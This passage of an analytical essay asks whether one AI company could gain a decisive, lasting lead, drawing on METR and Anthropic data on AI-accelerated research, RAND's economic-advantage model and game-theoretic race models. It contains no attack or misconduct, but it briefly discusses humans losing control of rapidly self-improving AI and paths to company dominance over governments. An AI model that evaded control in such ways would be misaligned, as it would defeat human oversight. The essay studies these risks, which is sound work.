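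Those estimates compare working with AI to working without it, but a company's lead depends on how much better its AI is than its competitors'. If every company works four times faster, none gains an advantage over the others. A company gains an advantage only from tools its rivals lack, such as a model its own staff use before anyone outside can buy it.

Outside measurements are less clear. In February, METR (2026) tried to update its study of how much AI speeds up software developers, but concluded that the new data were unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably measure time for people running several AI agents at once. After talking to participants, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than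 before, but it could not say by how much.

Two tests of how well AI models can speed up training code gave different results. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. METR used a harder starting point, the NanoGPT speedrun, a project whose contributors had already made a small language model train 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reported that six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, started from a highly optimised version and made only small contributions. People working on the project needed roughly 16 hours for each further one per cent improvement.

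The second test is closer to the situation of a leading company, which has already found the easy improvements. An AI that is superhuman at improving unoptimised code might add little there. But the METR comparison covers one small project, and models have been improving quickly.

Choosing what to research is harder to automate than running the experiments. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and had various models propose a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, rated the AI's proposal above the human's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when the human's choice left room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

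In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

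Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and major insights come years apart. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Anthropic also admits that progress may flatten for lack of computing power, energy or a new idea, though it thinks this is unlikely. The evidence so far makes a real acceleration of AI research plausible, but it doesn't show one company pulling further ahead of the others.

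### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) worked out when an early lead would fade and when it would reinforce itself. He modelled two economies, a leader and a follower, rather than two companies.

He tracks how far the leader is ahead in technology quality (how good its AI is), deployment (how much of its economy's work AI does) and hardware (how much AI it can physically run). Where investment responds slowly, he also tracks a gap in ordinary capital, such as factories. He measures each gap as a logarithm, so zero means parity and 0.5 means the leader is about 65% ahead. He assumes that AI can replace a human worker in any job, with one unit of AI labour worth between 1 and 16 people. The income gap is then 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of the technology and deployment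 gaps.

The gaps feed one another. Better technology makes AI worth deploying more widely, wider deployment yields experience that improves the technology, and higher income pays for hardware, which sets a ceiling on deployment. Other forces pull the gaps shut, because the follower imitates, licenses technology and builds data centres of its own. Once the initial head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, two equations govern the outcome:

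yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = b × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

Here β is the strength of learning from deployment, and ρ is how strongly better technology encourages deployment. The numbers a and b describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap closes, and at a = −0.14 the technology gap would halve about every five years. A positive a means the technology gap widens on its own, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

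Both gaps close only if a + b is less than zero and a × b is greater than β × ρ. Otherwise any lead, however small, grows. In Sytsma's "scaling wall" illustration, a and b are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of the closing forces, a × b, is 0.0625, while the product of the feedbacks, β × ρ, is only 0.005, so the follower catches up. In the "development flywheel" illustration, a and b are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. Here a × b is 0.04 and β × ρ is 0.81, so the leader pulls further ahead even though its technology keeps leaking to the follower.

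A shortage of hardware does not necessarily help the follower, because deployment then depends on how fast each side can build, and the richer side can build faster. If investment responds quickly and a + c + μ is below zero, the lead grows when β × μ is greater than a × (c + μ). Here c is the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself, and μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. Sytsma matches a μ of 0.003 to today's spending on computing infrastructure, about 0.3% of GDP a year. With a and c both at −0.2 and β at 0.9, β × μ is then 0.0027 and a × (c + μ) is 0.039, so the lead shrinks. If μ is 0.1, a wartime effort of around 10% of GDP, they are 0.09 and 0.02, so the lead grows.

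Sytsma calls a lead that keeps widening on its own a decisive economic advantage, or DEA. The follower cannot restore the balance in any useful time with the policies open to it, though a large outside shock still might. Because such a lead can widen very slowly, he calls it "DEA-100" if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. To get there from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

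He ran 4,000 simulations, drawing values at random from wide ranges and giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. These were the results after 20 simulated years:

| Head start | Investment responds | Gap closing | Gap widening, below 100-fold | DEA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | quickly | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | quickly | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
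| 6 months | slowly | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | quickly | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | slowly | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | quickly | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common, but the follower still catches up in about one run in five. In the middle group of runs, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years, a smaller advantage than the word "decisive" suggests.

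These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for a, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. He drew values of a evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, and about five-eighths of the runs, some 2,500, therefore assumed an intelligence explosion. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Of the other 1,500 or so runs, 82 produced such a gap, about one in eighteen, and 80 of those did so because income was reinvested in hardware. Sytsma had little evidence for the top of the range, which he reached by assuming, among other things, that only the leader automates its AI research and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up never leaks to the follower. Someone who doubts these assumptions should expect far fewer extreme outcomes.

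Even the runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap. That is much longer than the months Aschenbrenner suggests, although he was discussing military superiority, which might need a much smaller gap.

Sytsma also let the follower fight back once the leader was five times richer. The stronger of his two strategies combined restrictions on advanced chips with pressure on the leader's supply chains and construction. At full strength, it prevented the hundredfold gap in 92.8% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 11.5% of those with one. He concludes that the timing of the response matters more than its force.

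These results apply only in part to companies. The feedbacks have counterparts, since a popular AI product brings in experience and revenue, and revenue buys chips. But a follower company doesn't have to rely on its own income. Investors can give it billions because it is behind and they expect it to catch up, so earning less need not leave it with less hardware. Its engineers can move between firms more easily than workers can move between hostile countries, and it can buy the leader's product and use it in its own research. These differences should make leads between companies fade faster than leads between blocs. The main reason they might last longer is that a follower company cannot impose export controls on the leader.

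Sytsma's simulations also leave out armies, alliances and any loss of control over the AI.

### Ahead of which rivals?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether having better AI than its rivals would let a company dominate them. They imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels. People who expect a decisive advantage seem to think that, at some level, AI lets its owner dominate anyone one level below. But AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Very advanced AI would overwhelm today's militaries and companies, but competitors will also have advanced by the time anyone has it.

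This objection is persuasive if growth is steady. With a doubling every four months, a rival three months behind is always less than one doubling behind, however long the contest lasts. The objection is weaker near a blow-up date, because a ratio of 31 is almost five doublings. The argument therefore depends on whether research will accelerate in that way.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why an AI company would struggle to gain a large lead. Returns to extra computing power and data may diminish, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A follower can also distil a leading model, which means training its own model on the leader's answers. State hackers could steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a scale where level 5 means security against the best-resourced state attackers. A state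 that feared domination might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

They call none of this conclusive. AI might discover more efficient training methods without the same diminishing returns, and it might help companies secure their systems. A thief would also need the skill to run and improve what it stole. Some of the obstacles to keeping a lead are smaller between companies than between states, because a rival firm that stole a model or wrecked a data centre would be committing a crime. The rival would have to rely mostly on hiring, distillation and its own research.

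They also argue that an intelligence explosion might not give the leading company a decisive advantage, even if it widened the gap with rivals. Somebody would have to stay in control of the AI, and humans are most likely to lose control when AI systems build better ones very quickly and with poor supervision. If the leading company lost control, it would dominate nobody. This won't persuade someone confident of keeping control, but it does mean that the conditions most favourable to a lasting lead also make it least certain that the winner would be a company.

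### Anthropic's 2023 forecast

Anthropic's forecast concerned the generations of models that would follow those of 2025 and 2026. These have barely begun to appear, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Because it covered a group of companies, a change of leader within the group would not refute it, but it would fail if a company outside the group trained a model as good as theirs. The number of months by which outsiders and freely downloadable models lag behind the best models is a better measure than which company leads. If Anthropic was right, that lag should be lengthening. A constant lag would suggest steady growth in which followers never fall further behind.

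AI companies' leads were still shrinking when the forecast period began. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that skilled staff were moving between the leading laboratories and that many frontier models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run them. They also cited accusations that one developer had distilled a competitor's model. Anthropic caught up despite starting more than five years after OpenAI. METR found in 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure.

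None of this rules out a change later, because the forecast was about what would happen once AI contributed heavily to its own development. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future in which "AI labs" in general enjoy compounding gains. That is consistent with a small group pulling ahead together or with no lab pulling ahead.

### What a company would need that a state already has

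The military route to dominance is the most demanding. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the case for an American race to superintelligence and sets out what the first state would need to gain a decisive military advantage. The technology would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability, because if the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or see what was coming and intervene. It would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation, because the winner would not dominate a country that could still destroy a few of its cities.

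Katzke and Futerman grant these conditions only for the sake of argument. They contend that the same conditions make racing dangerous. If superintelligence could neutralize a nuclear arsenal, a nuclear-armed rival would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

They are writing about states, and they expect the cost to confine the first such project to well-resourced states that control laboratories, data centres and chip factories. A company would face the same nuclear condition and would lack several things that a state starts with:

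- **Force.** An AI company has security guards, not an army. A model that can design a drone swarm still needs factories to build it and someone to launch it. Cyberattacks need less equipment, but they can disable a government without putting anyone else in its place.
- **Territory.** The company's data centres stand on land that somebody else governs, and draw power from a grid that it usually doesn't own. It has no borders to defend and nowhere to retreat to.
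- **A compliant host government.** A state doesn't need permission to pursue dominance, whereas a company needs its own government to help, to look away or to notice too late.
- **Obedience.** Soldiers and officials generally accept that a state may give them orders. A company's staff can resign or go to the police, unless AI has already replaced them.

A capable enough AI might supply some of these itself, for instance by running robot factories. But the company would then need a larger lead, because it would have to build up what a state already has before anyone stopped it.

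A company may have a shorter path to sovereign power. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to give a state an advantage over other countries would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain. If a company's executives controlled the system, they might not need their own army, because they could come to dominate the government that had one. This seems the more plausible path for a company, but it still depends on the government failing to take control of the system first.

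### Acting before anyone can know

A lasting economic lead for a small group of companies seems possible, but world domination by one company seems much less likely. An executive can't tell from the size of the lead which of these is at stake. In the worked example, the leader is only 1.25 times ahead a year before the blow-up date, compared with 1.68 times under steady growth, so a company months away from an enormous advantage could look less dominant than an ordinary market leader.

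Waiting for proof is also risky. Sytsma finds that a follower's countermeasures lose much of their effect as the gap widens. Companies therefore have to decide how hard to compete before they know whether being first brings lasting dominance, and they will act on what they expect, whether or not it is true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that when one side races, the other can become convinced that it must race too, even if both would have been better off holding back.

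## Why would expecting dominance change how a company competes?

How hard a company competes depends on what it would gain by winning and what would happen to it if it quit. Economists call the difference between the winner's and the loser's payoffs the prize spread. If a company comes to believe that the first to build AGI will dominate everyone else, it has to revise its estimates of both the prize spread and the consequences of quitting.

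### Two contests with different stakes

Economists often study such rivalries with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. In the model, rivals spend money to win a prize, nobody gets the money back, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A company that spends $3 billion against a rival's $1 billion has a 75% chance of winning. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) draws on Tullock's model for its main example of firms developing a technology that could end in disaster.

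A company should keep spending until one more dollar adds just a dollar to what it can expect to win. If it spends x and its rivals together spend y, an extra dollar raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)². Multiplying that by the prize spread gives the value of the extra dollar. When n equal rivals all reason this way, the result is:

spending by each company = prize spread × (n − 1)/n²

With two companies, each spends a quarter of the spread, for a combined total of half. With three, each spends two-ninths, for a combined total of two-thirds.

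Suppose two companies compete for a market that is worth 100 to the winner and 60 to the runner-up, who keeps some of the customers. The spread between the two prizes is 40, so each company spends 10 trying to win. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected prize is 80, or 70 after spending. A company that leaves the market gets 0, so both stay.

Now suppose both companies believe that the winner will rule the loser. Winning is still worth 100, but losing is worth −100, which is much worse than going out of business. The gap between winning and losing is now 200, so each spends 50. The average prize is 0, so after spending 50, each expects to end up with −50. Neither leaves, because leaving would let the rival win and bring the full −100.

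A company that cared only about profit would leave any contest in which it expected a loss, because its investors could put their money elsewhere. If taking part in the market contest cost a further 80, perhaps for a data centre, each company would expect to lose 10 and would leave. The companies in the power contest already expect to lose 50, and they stay. They would do better to give up only if staying cost more than another 50.

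This result depends on the rival continuing alone. If both companies gave up and nobody built AGI, each would get 0 and be 50 better off, but neither can make that happen by itself.

### Enmity and the willingness to take risks

Companies in Tullock's model can only waste money, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams racing to build the first powerful AI can also cut back on safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, using the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

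For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.9 scores −0.1. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.2. The winner's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it doesn't cause a disaster. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success.

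Enmity in this sense doesn't require anyone to hate anyone. It is a ratio:

e = (own victory − rival's safe victory) / (own victory − disaster)

The numerator is the prize spread. If a disaster is worth −100 to each company, enmity is 40/200, or 0.2, in the market contest and 200/200, or 1, in the power contest. Expecting decisive advantage therefore raises enmity, even if each company's opinion of its rival's character hasn't changed.

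The teams' choices follow from a trade-off. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

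s = μ / (e × n)

If this is 1 or more, the teams choose total safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are two teams and μ is 1. In the market contest, enmity is 0.2, so s = 2.5 and both teams are completely safe. In the power contest, enmity is 1, so s = 0.5 and a disaster happens half the time. The technology and the teams' abilities are the same in both contests.

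Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

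Higher enmity makes disaster more likely in every column. Adding teams usually does too, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and the strongest of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

The three authors were surprised to find that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capability than when they don't. With that knowledge, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e. A team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1. So the more a team fears its rival's victory, the bigger the lead it needs to choose the same level of safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI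 Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are also particularly dangerous. AI companies publish test scores for their models, so they know a good deal about how close their rivals are, though less about their rivals' unreleased systems.

In this very simple model, the teams choose once, all feel the same enmity towards one another, and can't leave or be sued. The percentages depend heavily on μ, which nobody knows how to measure for AI, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues, without mathematics, that worry about a winner's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

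A worse potential disaster lowers enmity, which can cancel the effect of expecting dominance. If a disaster means human extinction and is worth −900 instead of −100, enmity in the power contest falls from 1 to 200/1,000, or 0.2, the same as in the market contest with the milder disaster. Brockman's 2018 argument against a reckless race uses the same reasoning. Many people who expect AGI to bring dominance also think it could kill everyone, and the two beliefs have opposite effects on their behaviour.

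*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race to superintelligence or pause. If the race ends safely, the winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from losing control of the AI can exceed anything the winner could gain. If the catastrophe would be harmful enough, both states pause out of self-interest. When W falls from 1 to 0.7, a joint pause is stable at a lower level of harm, so a smaller gap between winning and losing makes restraint easier.

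### Speeding up or holding back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, models the same choice more simply. Two countries can each develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risk. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss, c, from the added danger. A country that holds back while the other accelerates still has some chance, x, of getting there first, but x is below one half.

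If its rival holds back, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) on average and loses c. When the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. When c is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which both holding back and both accelerating are stable outcomes. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a coordination game. They call it a trust dilemma because each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would.

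Restraint can be possible in the market contest but not in the power contest, even when x and c are the same in both. Suppose x is 0.3 and c is 20. In the market contest, a company that accelerates gains 0.2 × 40, or 8, which is less than 20, so restraint is possible. In the power contest, it gains 0.2 × 200, or 40, which is more than 20, so both companies race. Abraham and her co-authors assume that B is positive, so the loser in their model always ends up with something, but their condition depends only on the difference between A and B.

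If the rival is already accelerating, c makes no difference to the decision, because both sides will bear it in any case. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds a model on this. In the model, whoever comes second loses its sovereignty and a disaster harms everyone equally, so the size of the disaster cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy. Players deploy even when they expect the result to be worse than nothing, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", and making the disaster worse enlarges that region.

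That conclusion is too strong for a leading AI company. The cancellation happens only if a player who waits is as likely to suffer a disaster as one who deploys. A company that does a large share of the most advanced research can probably reduce the danger at least a little by slowing down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the winner's own precautions determine the risk, so the cancellation does not occur.

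Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose over many rounds. AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability p, and the countries then earn some income from the progress they have made. Call this income C if both hold back, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one strategy until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

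In the power contest the bracket equals 20. If p is 0.9, meaning AGI probably won't arrive this round, holding back has to earn only about 2.2 more per round than accelerating alone. If p is 0.5, it has to earn 20 more. Expecting AGI soon makes restraint harder, much as expecting a bigger prize does.

Abraham and her co-authors wrote about governments and list private firms among the things their model leaves out. Their reasoning about the spread carries over to companies, but two of the other terms probably look worse for restraint:

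- **Income along the way.** A company that releases a better model while its rival holds back will usually take some of its rival's customers, so F is likely to exceed C. A country has less reason to expect this kind of immediate reward.
- **The shared cost.** Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while a country bears the harm to its whole population. In any disaster short of extinction, c is therefore smaller for a company's owners than for its country.

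But unlike rival states, companies can sign contracts that a court will enforce. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) works through a series of similar games between states. It finds that adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems, could create conditions for cooperation.

### Companies also race for money

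Racing alone doesn't show that a company is after power. *Patent races* (Belleflamme, 2014) describes races in which two or more firms pursue the same new product or process. In the simplest version, the first to succeed gets the patent and the others get nothing. Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) modelled how the number of competitors affects how much firms invest and how quickly they innovate. Two drug companies may rush to patent the same molecule, keep their results secret and spend heavily on it without either seeking power over the other.

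The mathematics supports this objection. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) showed that contests like Tullock's and patent races can give their players the same incentives. Suppose a patent is worth 200 to the winner and nothing to the loser. The spread is 200, so each of two firms spends 50, as in the power contest. Each now expects to gain 50 instead of losing 50, but only because every outcome, including leaving, is 100 higher. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change what a rational player does, so an observer couldn't tell the two contests apart from the spending alone.

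The pursuit of money could also explain a dangerous race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies competing for a commercial prize. The winner ends up with four times as much as each loser, but the losers still have valuable businesses unless there is a catastrophe. Each company improves its chance of winning by arriving earlier, and it counts only a third of the danger its speed adds because it ignores the harm to the other two.

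Gan follows the companies from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. These are the results under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race for the prize | 18 | 75% |
| Each chooses its own speed, but arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 55 | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all three, to maximise their combined value | 69 | 6% |

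Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the advantage of arriving early at whatever level would make the companies choose that pace. The figures therefore don't show that real companies would race this fast for money. At the level Gan set, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. That isn't absurd for a commercial market, so the model does show that a reckless race doesn't require a struggle over sovereignty.

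One possible sign of a power contest is that companies race even though they think the danger is high. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can watch each other's progress. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and until then even the firm that is behind keeps earning. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. A company that believed the risk was that high and raced anyway would seem to want something other than profit.

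Profit-seekers can also fail to stop racing. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found that firms may race until disaster if they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or if they doubt that the rival is rational. AI companies can hide what their unreleased systems can do, so a company that races despite the danger might only be badly informed about its competitors.

A better test is whether money could compensate the loser. In the patent race each firm expects to gain 50, so it would sell out to its rival for any larger sum. The rival could pay up to 150 and be no worse off, because it would then get the whole 200 without a contest. At a price of 100, both would be better off. In the power contest no payment would be enough, because the winner could take the money back.

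The same problem affects promises to share the prize. Suppose the two companies in the market contest sign a contract under which the winner pays the runner-up 10. The prizes become 90 and 70, the spread falls to 20, and each company spends 5 and expects to net 75. Tan's proposed cures for the AGI race include legal liability for unsafe deployment and clauses that oblige the winner to give away part of its windfall. Both would work well between ordinary firms, but not against a winner strong enough to ignore the courts, which is the kind of winner Tan's model describes.

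The loser of a patent race can keep some power over the winner. *Publish or Perish*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, criticises economists for assuming that the loser "quietly vanishes from the scene". A firm that expects to lose can publish its findings, which may stop its rival from getting the patent. At worst, the firm loses what it spent. A company under a rival's rule would have no comparable option.

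A company competing for power would refuse a sale that made its owners rich, or keep going even if it expected to lose money in the long run. Expected long-run losses are better evidence of this than annual losses, since many start-ups lose money for years in the hope of large profits later. A refusal to sell is not conclusive either, because the owners may think the company is worth more than the offer.

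### High enmity without ambition

A leader can fear a rival's victory without wanting power. Someone who thinks a competitor's AGI would be bad for humanity puts a large negative value on losing, just as someone who fears for their own freedom does. Musk wrote about DeepMind in this way, as Sutskever and Brockman did about Musk. The reason for the fear makes no difference in the *Racing to the Precipice* model. Two altruists with an enmity of 1, each convinced that the other would misuse AGI, would be as likely to cause a disaster as two aspiring dictators with the same enmity.

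However, altruists should also care more about disaster, which lowers their enmity. Someone who takes a disaster to mean extinction can have an enmity close to 1 only if they believe a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction. That is a very harsh judgment of another AI company, and a leader who makes it casually, perhaps after a quarrel, could accept enormous risks for no good reason.

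Ambition and fear can lead to the same spending. Suppose two ambitious leaders value winning at 260, because they would enjoy the power, and losing at 60, as in the market contest. The difference is 200, so each spends 50 and expects to net 110. Two fearful leaders who value winning at 100 and losing at −100 face the same difference and also spend 50 each, but each expects to net −50.

Fearful and ambitious leaders would respond differently to an offer to call off the race, with a reliable guarantee that nobody would build AGI. If the offer were accepted, everyone would get 0. The fearful leaders should accept, because each would be 50 better off. The ambitious leaders should refuse, because each would give up 110. But the two companies in the market contest would also refuse, because each would give up 70. Accepting is therefore a sign of fear, while refusing could reflect either ambition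 or an ordinary wish for profit.

Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that every team feels the same enmity towards every other team. OpenAI's charter implies that a leader who is worried about humanity should feel much less enmity towards a rival with the right values, but a leader who wants power for its own sake would resist losing to anyone.

The remedies also depend on what the leaders want. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. Two altruists might only need to agree on what AGI is for and how to keep it safe. Ambitious leaders would also have to agree on who is in charge, which OpenAI's founders could not do in 2017.

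## Does fear of a rival's victory create a security dilemma between companies?

AI companies could end up in a race even if nobody running them wanted power over anyone else and all of them would stop if they could be sure their rivals had stopped too. This could happen through a security dilemma, in which the steps each company takes to protect itself frighten the others. Jervis argued that the strength of this dilemma among states depends largely on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether anyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

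### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Attack has the advantage, in Jervis's sense, when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its land than to defend one's own. This depends partly on cost and partly on timing. If a state can offset each dollar of its rival's offensive spending with less than a dollar of defence, each response is smaller than the step that provoked it, and an arms race dies down. If the side that strikes first usually wins, a crisis can become a war that neither side wanted.

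For an AI company, the equivalent of attacking is building a lead large enough to take away its rivals' independence. The rivals defend themselves by staying close behind. Defence currently seems cheaper, because followers can usually reach a given level of capability for less than the leader spent.

How long companies have to respond to a rival's lead depends on whether AI research will accelerate itself. If it does, a company that moves first could be too far ahead to catch before the others respond. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that the reward for being first gives Washington and Beijing a reason to launch an unfinished, unsafe AGI just to stop the other from deploying first. A company that expected the same reward would have the same reason to launch too early.

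Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack has the advantage over defence, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. Before 1914, Bismarck's quick victories had led European statesmen to expect the next war to be short, cheap and decisive. They armed heavily, looked for allies early and felt pressure to mobilise first. Once the war began, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. AI companies would be making a similar mistake if they prepared for an intelligence explosion that never came.

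The other condition is easier to meet with some weapons than with others. A fort can stop an invader but cannot be used to invade another country. Jervis argues that where states can rely on forts, peaceful states can recognise each other, get early warning of an aggressor and agree to ban weapons useful for attack.

Building a more capable AI model isn't purely defensive, because the model a company needs to keep up with its rivals is the same one it would need to get ahead of them. Even narrower defensive work has this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that tools for finding software flaws can help attackers exploit those flaws as well as help owners fix them.

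Some of what AI companies do is clearly defensive. Protecting a model from theft doesn't threaten anyone, just as reinforcing a missile silo doesn't make it easier to strike first. But better security does little to protect a company that fears a rival will outgrow it. Hatz reports that even safety research can increase the danger in the model by Stafford and colleagues, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

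Jervis also thought that states usually get some warning, since offensive weapons take time to build and are hard to hide. AI gives less warning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says that outsiders can verify nuclear weapons, but that AGI development inside commercial clouds is extraordinarily difficult to monitor. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that estimates of AI capabilities are so imprecise that rivals are likely to disagree about the balance of power.

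Jervis combined his two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but all sides may be able to feel secure |
| **Everyone can tell attack from defence** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

AI companies belong in the top row. If progress is steady and followers can keep up, they are on the right, where a company can tolerate a rival's lead. If the first company to build AGI will leave the others behind, they are on the left, in the world that Jervis compares to Europe before the First World War. A company's leaders can therefore move from the right to the left just by coming to expect decisive advantage.

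A stronger advantage for attack may not always make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Their welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage. As the balance shifts towards attack, their welfare falls and then partly recovers.

### Companies founded as counterweights

Three leading AI companies began partly in response to other AI companies. Altman, Musk and their co-founders set up OpenAI in 2015 so that Google would not be alone in building AGI. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk founded xAI as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes what Jervis called the spiral model, in which states that seek only security drive each other into fiercer competition. The three foundings look like such a spiral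 if the founders' motives were defensive and their rivals felt threatened anyway.

OpenAI's founders believed one another about DeepMind, but two of them, Sutskever and Brockman, were the first to doubt Musk, its leading funder, when he said he did not want to control AGI himself.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's leaders believed that Anthropic's founders were mainly concerned with safety. That may soon have stopped mattering, because even a rival who thought the founders were entirely sincere would have had reason to worry after reading Anthropic's 2023 forecast of an uncatchable lead.

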